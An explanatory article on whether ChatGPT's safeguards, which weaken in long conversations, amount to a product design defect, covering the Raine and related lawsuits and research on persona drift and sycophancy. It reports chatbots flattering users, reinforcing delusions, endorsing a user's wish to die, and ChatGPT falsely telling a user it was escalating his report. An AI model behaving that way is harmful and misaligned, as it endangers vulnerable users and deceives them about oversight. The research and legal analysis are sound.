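# Design-defect liability for AI safeguards known to weaken in long use

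## What OpenAI acknowledged and how product liability works

Design-defect liability is the part of product liability law that holds a company responsible for harm caused by a product's design. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards in its chatbot, ChatGPT, can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. The same day, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Other families and users have since brought similar suits. The plaintiffs ask the courts to treat a chatbot roughly like a car or a power tool, and to find that OpenAI released ChatGPT with a dangerous design.

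### The statement of 26 August 2025

In one paragraph of *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in mental distress, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange goes on. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards".

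OpenAI's concession is fairly specific. The company described ordinary use, in which a person in distress keeps talking, and did not mention users who trick the system. It judged the bad reply by its own standards, which leaves little room to argue that the reply was acceptable. It also said it had "learned over time" about the weakness, which suggests a pattern rather than a single fault.

OpenAI did not give a failure rate, say how many messages it takes before reliability starts to fall, or name the models that have the weakness. GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and OpenAI reported that it gave over 25% fewer undesirable replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the earlier model Adam Raine had used. That figure does not separate short conversations from long ones. Most important for a lawsuit, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the problem. Its post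 is good evidence of what it knew in August 2025, but Adam Raine died four months before, so his parents need other evidence of what OpenAI knew, or should have known, while he was using the product.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. In May 2026, almost nine months after its first post, OpenAI was still working on risks that emerge over time, and it announced further updates for them in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

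### Safeguards and long conversations

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful replies. ChatGPT has several layers of them. The first is safety training, in which the developer trains the model to refuse, redirect or respond carefully to dangerous requests. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with supportive language. It also wrote that ChatGPT should direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States is the 988 crisis line. Another layer consists of classifiers, which are programs that scan text for dangerous content. When they identify a reply that goes against the safety training, the system blocks it. Protections are stronger for minors and for people who have not logged in.

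ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions, and a small team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. The break reminder is a small detail, but it has some legal interest because it means OpenAI was already treating session length as something its product should respond to.

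Safeguards are layered so that one can catch what another misses. But OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had also let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated its severity too low. The classifiers matter most late in a long conversation, when the safety training is least dependable. OpenAI did not say whether the classifiers also become less accurate as conversations get longer.

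In technical terms, a conversation is long when the model has a lot of text to work from. Each turn consists of a user's message and the model's reply. For every new reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, because the model does not remember earlier turns as a person would. This text, together with any standing instructions from the developer, is the model's context. The context may be a page or two at the tenth turn, but after several hundred turns it can be as long as a book, nearly all of it written by this user and the model. The context also has a maximum size, and once a conversation exceeds it, the software must drop or condense the older parts.

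The word "degrade" is therefore a little misleading. Safety training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it replies to a context, and those stay the same during a conversation. The growing context shifts the model's behaviour away from what the training produced in short exchanges. This is more like brake fade than tyre wear. Brakes that grip well at the top of a long descent lose force as they heat up and recover once they cool, and this happens in every car of that design.

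Opening a new chat can partly restore the safeguards, but the new context may lack earlier signs of danger. The model may then fail to take the care it would have taken with a user who mentioned suicide the day before. For this reason, OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it was researching ways to keep the model's behaviour sound across several conversations. ChatGPT also has a memory feature that carries information about a user from one chat to the next. The plaintiffs consider that feature dangerous because, they say, it stored intimate details and deepened users' dependence. Long use can thus mean one very long conversation or many shorter ones over months, and OpenAI's remark about safety training applies most directly to a single long conversation.

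### Kinds of defect and kinds of liability

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Congress has never passed a general product liability statute, so state courts and legislatures make the rules. Federal courts also apply state law when they hear disputes between citizens of different states. The rules are similar in much of the country, partly because many judges draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its 1998 Restatement on products sorts defects into three kinds.

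A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. A failure to warn is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. Most states recognise strict liability claims for all three, according to George Mason University's teaching slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

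A safeguard that weakens in long conversations seems to be a design defect, although OpenAI's statement that its systems had at times failed to "behave as intended" makes it sound like a manufacturing defect. Everyone who talks to a given version of ChatGPT talks to the same model, so no user's copy is worse than another's. The model's replies vary because the software picks words partly by chance, but the tendency to go wrong more often in long conversations is part of its design. The plaintiffs have framed their claims accordingly. The Raines' suit, as MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* summarises it, includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each in both strict liability and negligence.

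Courts judge designs by two main tests, and California's courts use both. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective when its avoidable risks outweigh the benefits of keeping it as it is. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective when it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

Strict liability and negligence differ in what the plaintiff must prove about the company. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless. The California Supreme Court adopted strict liability for products in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck the user's head. He had to prove only that a defect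 in the tool injured him while he was using it as the manufacturer intended.

Suppose two developers release identical chatbots whose safeguards weaken after several hundred messages. The first tested long conversations by every method available and found no problem. The second found the problem and released the chatbot anyway. A negligence claim against the first will probably fail because it took reasonable care, while the second looks careless. In a strict liability claim over the design, the court judges the chatbot rather than the developer's conduct, so in principle both developers win or both lose. In practice the two kinds of claim differ less, because the risk-utility test overlaps with much of a negligence case and many courts count only the risks that the maker could have foreseen.

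In California, a plaintiff can bring a failure-to-warn claim under strict liability, but must still show that the risk was known or scientifically knowable when the company distributed the product.

The choice of claim also affects what a jury may hear about later repairs. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. California courts exclude such evidence in negligence cases but have allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A plaintiff suing in California state court under strict liability could therefore use OpenAI's updates of October 2025 and May 2026 as evidence of a defect, while a federal court might exclude them.

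### The lawsuits up to December 2026

In November 2025, about ten weeks after the Raines sued, lawyers for seven more sets of plaintiffs asked the Judicial Council of California, which governs the state's courts, to coordinate their cases with the Raines' before one judge. Under coordination, each plaintiff keeps a separate case, but one judge decides the pretrial questions they all share. The lawyers argued that all the cases involved the same defendants, product and expected defences. They also pointed out that there were almost no appellate decisions on harm from chatbots, so judges in different counties might well contradict one another.

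Their petition describes the product's dangers mainly as features that draw users in: its memory, humanlike manner, tendency to flatter and agree, and constant availability. It covers safeguards through a broader allegation that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and guardrails. Safety degradation is therefore one of several arguments in these cases, and a plaintiff could win on the others without a court deciding how the law treats a safeguard that weakens.

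Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers twelve cases, the original eight and four added later. Five are from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines, who had sued first, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son. Murphy halted all twelve cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge could take over. In California the usual challenge of this kind is a demurrer, a request to end a case before anyone gathers evidence because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim.

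The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431), went to Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In early August 2026 he approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. On 14 October the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, all of which they expected to join the proceeding.

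By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article also reported that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law, while the families say that its design choices are product defects. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

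Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight new complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. That charge depends on what the company told the public, so a state can win on it without proving a design defect.

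One private case pending in federal court concerns the same deaths as First County Bank's suit. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT over several months. The bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in December 2025. Later that month Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in Northern California. Lyons alleges that ChatGPT's replies confirmed and expanded Soelberg's paranoid delusions, including the belief that his mother was trying to kill him.

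In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss *Lyons v. OpenAI* or pause it during the state proceeding. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that his five-page order rests on "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The two estates bring the same kinds of claim, but Seeborg reasoned that a design that encourages violence towards others and a design that encourages self-harm raise questions that could have different answers. The order does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

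He also wrote that failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge of the risk, "actual or constructive" (constructive knowledge is what a company should have known), and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may not be the same as the risk of his harming his mother. This matters in every case in which a plaintiff relies on the August 2025 post, because the defendants' knowledge has to be of the danger that came about. OpenAI's example of a weakening safeguard concerned suicide. In the same post, OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT might fail to recognise a delusion as dangerous and could subtly reinforce it, but it did not mention the length of the conversation there. A family whose case is about suicide can quote the passage on long conversations almost as it stands, while Soelberg's estate has to argue that knowing about one kind of failure should have alerted OpenAI to another.

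### The question

Does knowing that a safeguard weakens in long use, and offering the product anyway, make the design defective?

On a strict reading of the textbook rule, knowledge cannot make a design defective, because the design is just as dangerous when its maker is unaware of the danger. The two imaginary developers above had the same chatbot. But a developer that knew of a weakness will find it hard to call the risk unforeseeable, and if it knew for long enough, it also had time to look for a safer design. Knowledge counts directly in claims of negligence and failure to warn. It can also lead to punitive damages, which California allows against a company that consciously disregarded a danger to others. The disagreement is over how much of this belongs in the design claim and how much concerns the company's conduct rather than its product.

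The answer may also depend on when the harm occurred. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family filed one of the October 2026 suits, died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's post. His family hardly needs to prove that OpenAI knew safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but it may have more trouble showing that they failed him for that reason. OpenAI had reported large improvements by then, and his father's statement, published by Tech Justice Law (2026), mentions "a few conversations" over three months. The Raines are in nearly the opposite position. Their son talked to ChatGPT for months before OpenAI announced any of those improvements, and they have to establish how much the company knew by April 2025.

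## How much safeguards weaken in long conversations

A long conversation can be riskier than a short one even when the safeguards never weaken. Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a fixed 0.1% chance of a serious lapse, such as encouraging a user who has mentioned suicide. The chance of at least one lapse in *n* replies is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 2% over 20 replies and 63% over 1,000. The risk grows through exposure alone, because the thousandth reply is as safe as the first but the user has taken the same small risk more often.

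Degradation means that the chance of a safeguard failing on each reply rises as a conversation goes on. If it rose steadily from 0.1% at the start to 1% at the thousandth reply, the first 20 replies would carry a total risk of about 2%, and the last 20 about 18%. Detecting degradation therefore requires comparing late replies with early ones. A count of heavy users who came to harm would mix degradation with the added risk of receiving more replies.

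The difference between exposure and degradation could matter in court. A plaintiff who can show only exposure is complaining about the basic failure rate, which every user faces and no developer is likely to reduce to zero. Degradation is a specific behavior of the product under sustained use, and OpenAI described it in August 2025. Starting a new chat helps with degradation but not with exposure, because every new reply still carries the basic risk.

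The formula treats each reply as independent of the others, which is probably too simple. A bad reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so in practice lapses may cluster, for example with a dozen poor replies after a hundred sound ones.

### Why later replies can be worse

One likely cause is that developers train their models mostly on short exchanges. Such training includes many first mentions of suicide, but very few cases like the two-hundredth message from someone who has brought the subject up thirty times. Statistical models do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation, because developers keep their training data private, but OpenAI's later work fits it. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had changed ChatGPT's training to help it recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation, and that safe replies in long conversations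 became more common. If the new training caused the improvement, the earlier training probably included too little of this kind.

Safeguards may also weaken because of how a model uses its context. When the model picks the next word, a calculation called attention gives every earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to a fixed total. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are at the top of the context, so they compete for weight with everything written since. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a system prompt gave a model a character to play. The model strayed from the character within a few turns as it paid less attention to the prompt. This explains well why written instructions fade, but less well why safety training does, since that training is in the model's parameters and not in its context.

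Accumulated text might also tip a model suddenly. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) use a toy version of attention to explain why chatbots invent court cases. Their model has four kinds of content, each represented by a short list of numbers. It keeps a weighted average of the text so far and produces whichever kind matches that average best. Given a request for a legal brief, it produces two pieces of neutral fact, six of correct legal analysis and then a fabrication, with no change to the model and no new request. However, this result depends on the numbers they chose. Fabricated content matches a run of correct analysis slightly better than correct analysis matches itself (0.72 against 0.64), so the model was bound to switch to fabrication once enough correct analysis had accumulated. The example illustrates how a fixed model can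 change course as text accumulates, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards fail in this way.

### Drift from the assistant character

A language model first learns to imitate all sorts of speakers from a huge body of text. Later training gets it to play one character by default, a helpful and harmless assistant. Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked inside models for a different kind of change, a slip out of that character during an ordinary conversation.

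Researchers tested three models that anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They averaged these numbers for each role and for the model's default character. Subtracting the average across all roles from the default average gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is at that point.

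Researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with one of three larger models playing the user. All three models tested stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing conversations, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern was the same whichever larger model played the user.

The cause of the drift matters for a design claim. The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, and much less on the model's previous position. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. These results don't fit a simple account in which safety training weakens with each turn. A fifteen-turn conversation about code moved the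 model little from the assistant character, while emotional disclosures moved it away.

Length may still matter indirectly. A long conversation with someone in distress contains one disclosure after another, each partly a response to what the model has just written. This finding might be more useful to a plaintiff than one that safeguards weaken with length alone, because it links the weakness to the users most at risk.

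Lu and colleagues also found that models further from the assistant end gave more harmful replies, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. They measured this by assigning the model a role and then making an openly harmful request, which is not how most distressed people use a chatbot. Their case studies are closer to ordinary use. In one, the user comes to believe that Qwen is conscious and mentions that relatives are worried. Qwen hedges at first but later replies, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama is cautious at first with a lonely user, then claims a special relationship, and finally endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind. These conversations show that such replies can occur, but they were chosen as examples and can't be used to estimate how often.

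The remedy they tested, activation capping, sets a floor under the model's position on the axis. At each chosen layer of the model, the software replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and *τ* is the floor. When the position is above the floor, the second term is zero and nothing changes. When it is below, the software adds just enough of *v* to bring it back up. The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which is roughly where ordinary assistant replies fall. The best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

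Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That figure comes from prompts written to make a model play a harmful character, so it is more relevant to deliberate attacks than to long use. The evidence on ordinary drift comes from replaying the case studies with capping on. The capped Llama identified the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress, and the capped Qwen stopped reinforcing the user's delusion. The replays reused the original user messages, so we don't know how the conversations would have gone if the users had seen the better replies.

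It is also unclear whether a developer could simply add capping to a commercial chatbot. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models, the most capable of the day, and they described making the method work in real products as an open challenge. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026) reports that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. A model's normal state in another language may already be below the English floor, in which case capping would alter good replies. It may instead be so far above the floor that the model could drift a long way before capping had any effect.

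### Agreement with the user

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training on human feedback, because people tend to give better ratings to replies that agree with them. It is less clear whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic as a conversation goes on, but even a constant level can do more damage in a long conversation than a short one.

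*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. A simulated user starts out 50:50 on which of two claims is true. In each round the user voices an opinion, tending to favour whichever claim currently seems more likely. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and gives the user one. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced and making up evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

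With these settings, each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the false claim. That takes twelve more replies in favour of the claim than against it (99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹² is about 130). A ten-round conversation is therefore too short to produce a catastrophic spiral, however sycophantic the chatbot is, while a 100-round conversation is more than long enough for one.

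Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy (π). Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and occurred in half the conversations when every reply was. The paper cites an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50–70% of the time. A chatbot that made up random evidence, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm than a sycophantic one. Limiting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them, because the chatbot could still leave out facts that contradicted the user's opinion.

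The chatbot in this model follows the same rule in round 100 as in round 1, with the same chance of a sycophantic reply, and only the user changes. A developer could therefore test for degradation, find none, and still have a product that becomes more dangerous the longer people use it. This also differs somewhat from exposure, since no single reply needs to be a serious lapse. However, the percentages mean little outside the model, because the simulated user has no friends, no other sources and no reason to stop talking, and Chandra and colleagues chose their settings for plausibility without fitting them to real conversations.

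Real conversations provide some support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the logs of people who went through delusional spirals. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and claimed that other people admired the user in 3.6%. They sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. These percentages are averages over all messages, so they can't show whether the flattery increased over time. Because the logs come from people who had spirals, they also can't show how often such flattery doesn't lead to one.

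In one of the longest known examples, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks for nearly a month in May 2025 to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that software could have detected the problem, but it does not show whether OpenAI was running those tools on the conversation at the time. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI.

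### What developers have measured

Developers have far more data than outside researchers, and OpenAI has published more of it than most. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though some people fall into more than one group. With 800 million weekly users, that means about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can move the estimates a lot. The estimates also don't measure how well ChatGPT replies,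 and most of these people may well get good replies. But if ChatGPT failed 1% of the users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

In the same post, OpenAI reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". The test used long conversations based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI added that the safety of the October version of GPT-5 "holds up better over long conversations" when users ask for self-harm instructions. This second claim is about degradation itself, and it implies that reliability still falls over long conversations, but more slowly than before.

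The 95% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say what it counted. If it means that 95% of these difficult conversations contained no bad reply, it is quite a good result. If it means that 95% of individual replies were acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of at least one failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gives more detail. A system card describes how a developer tested a new model. OpenAI explained that its offline tests, which it runs before release, are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain bad replies from older models. The new model has to give a sound reply despite that history. The scores below show how often the faster "Instant" versions did so in the categories closest to the lawsuits.

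| Category | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

The improvement between August and October is very large for mental health, a category that covers delusions, psychosis and mania. Plaintiffs will no doubt point out that OpenAI achieved it in about seven weeks. But the next model, released less than six weeks later, was somewhat worse on mental health and emotional reliance, so safety gains in one version don't automatically carry over to the next. When OpenAI measured replies to real users during trials of GPT-5.1, the mental health results seemed slightly better than before, but it had little confidence in the difference because bad replies were rare and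 the trials were small.

These scores are also unreliable for tracking change over time. In October, OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 50% on emotional reliance. A few weeks later, the same version scored 68.8%, as the table shows. The model had not changed, so the test or the grading must have. OpenAI has warned that its measurements may not be comparable from one publication to the next.

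The May 2026 figures have the same problem. OpenAI reported that safe replies in long single conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gave no starting rates. A model that was already 95% reliable can't give 50% more safe replies, so either the new test was much harder than October's or OpenAI meant that failures had fallen by half. For risks that emerge across several conversations, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In tests across conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

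By September 2026 OpenAI was testing for situations in which only the conversation as a whole reveals that a user is in danger or dangerous. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains over earlier models on all of these tests. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, such as classifiers, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. They are therefore more useful for judging whether the safety training has improved than for estimating what happens to users of the full product.

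Anthropic's results show how much a score depends on whether the test is a single message or a conversation. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of single requests involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, scored 64% in tests with several turns, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The two sets of tests used different models and different cases, but the drop from about 99% to 64% is large enough to take seriously. Mythos Preview scored 94% in the tests with several turns. The summary links that rise to updated graders, which check, among other things, whether the model refers users to crisis services, so it is difficult to say how much of the 30-point gain came from better replies.

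Later Claude models did not improve steadily either. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns and somewhat worse on single harmful requests. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved both. Changing a system prompt is quick and inexpensive, but its instructions can be expected to weaken if accumulated text draws the model's attention away from them. Other companies that build products on Claude would also need to write their own system prompts.

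The more informative results on Google's chatbot, Gemini, come from outside the company. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes training Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to encourage people to seek help, which is an aim rather than a measured result. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested Gemini on 13 mental health topics common among teenagers for its report *Gemini with Teen Protections*. Gemini could give helpful and empathetic advice only when prompts were short and the condition was obvious. In longer exchanges it failed to connect a series of symptoms, mirrored the user's emotions and became sycophantic. The report gives no failure rate, so its findings can't be compared directly with OpenAI's percentages, but they describe the same pattern in another company's product.

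### Whether the problem has shrunk since GPT-4o

The problem has probably shrunk a good deal since GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. In the most direct comparison, from October 2025, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on other mental health problems. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, which is fair for such judgements but makes these percentages somewhat imprecise.

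Even after those reductions, around half or more of the undesired replies remained. The comparison covered difficult conversations in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. For long conversations, OpenAI's 95% figure and its later gains suggest real progress, but all of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which is defending against dozens of lawsuits and changed its tests over that time.

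Outside testers have been less impressed. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) acknowledged that leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still rated the risk to teenagers who use them for emotional support as unacceptable. Almost a year later, *ChatGPT for Teens' Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) described a watchdog's finding that the version for teenagers still encouraged them to keep chatting and lacked several safety features OpenAI had promised. Developers seem to have made most progress where the danger is explicit, but long conversations are often dangerous in less obvious ways.

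Almost all the measurements so far rely on simulated or scripted users, which seriously limits them. A simulated user doesn't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or come back every night for months. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated conversations probably differ from real ones, and called for a study with human participants. Their conversations also stopped at 15 turns, whereas Brooks's went on for a million words. OpenAI's scripted histories are longer, but they test whether a new model can recover from an old model's mistakes, not whether it would gradually lead a real person from an innocent first message into the same kind of conversation.

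Live data avoids some of these problems, but serious failures are rare, and a company may never learn what happened to a user after the chat ended. A plaintiff's own chat log might therefore be better evidence of degradation than any published score. An expert could find similar messages near the beginning and end of the log, then rerun each one many times on the same version of the model, with and without the preceding conversation. If sound replies became rarer only with the long history included, that would be degradation, and exposure alone could not explain it.

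## The view that known weakening is a design defect

The Raines argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking, even in a crisis, and that its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. The argument depends on both claims, because fading safeguards would do little damage in a product that people used for two minutes at a time, and a chatbot that holds someone's attention for hours would be much less dangerous if its safeguards lasted. The first amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the family's lawyers filed in October 2025, contains the fullest version of the argument. The Raines still have to prove its allegations.

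### Features that keep a conversation going

The Raines mainly challenge a change in OpenAI's written rules for its models. Guidelines from 2022 listed self-harm among the inappropriate content that the model should refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Under the new rules, the model was to let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines allege that in February 2025, two months before their son died, OpenAI went further and moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

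They consider the resulting instructions contradictory because the model was not supposed to encourage self-harm but had to stay in the conversation whatever happened and "assume best intentions" about the user.

The old rule may have been narrower than the Raines suggest. They describe it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guideline they reproduce covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A user who says he feels suicidal is not obviously asking for such content. The Raines also date the end of the rule to May 2024 in their main account and to February 2025 in their design-defect claim. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. If the rule ended in May 2024, he never used the product under it, and its removal can't by itself explain why his use grew so quickly in spring 2025.

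The other features they attack are part of GPT-4o itself: its memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, its sycophancy, and its habit of writing as a sympathetic person would, with phrases like "I'm here for you". On sycophancy, *Raine v. OpenAI* cites OpenAI's concession that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Raines allege that when Adam mentioned suicide, ChatGPT expressed concern and then invited him to keep talking. They also allege more than 650 messages a day near the end, which presumably includes ChatGPT's replies, since elsewhere they count over 300 messages from Adam in a single day.

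### What OpenAI's systems allegedly detected

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image their son Adam sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. They say Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, whose memory had recorded that he was 16.

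The last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although OpenAI had advertised accuracy of up to 99.8% for this software. The software seems to have assessed the picture alone, while anyone who had read the previous months of messages would have recognised the danger. This is a serious failure in long use, but it differs from the weakening OpenAI described in August 2025. A classifier that doesn't process the earlier conversation doesn't get worse as the conversation grows, but it misses more and more relevant context.

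According to the Raines, OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations for signs of crisis. They write that such an analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs, which implies that OpenAI did not run it on Adam's chats. They do allege that OpenAI scored individual messages in real time, and OpenAI's records should settle whether it did. This matters because scores from the time would be evidence of what information the company had, whereas scores an expert produced afterwards from the chat logs would show only what it could have found out.

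### Testing with single messages

The Raines' best figures on weakening come from OpenAI's own tests. They say the GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August 2025, indicates that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with one harmful request at a time, ending each test after a single reply. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in multi-turn dialogues, the score fell to 73.5%, so it failed about one time in four.

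If OpenAI relied on single-prompt tests, it released its product without testing the safeguards under the more demanding conditions of long conversations. The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

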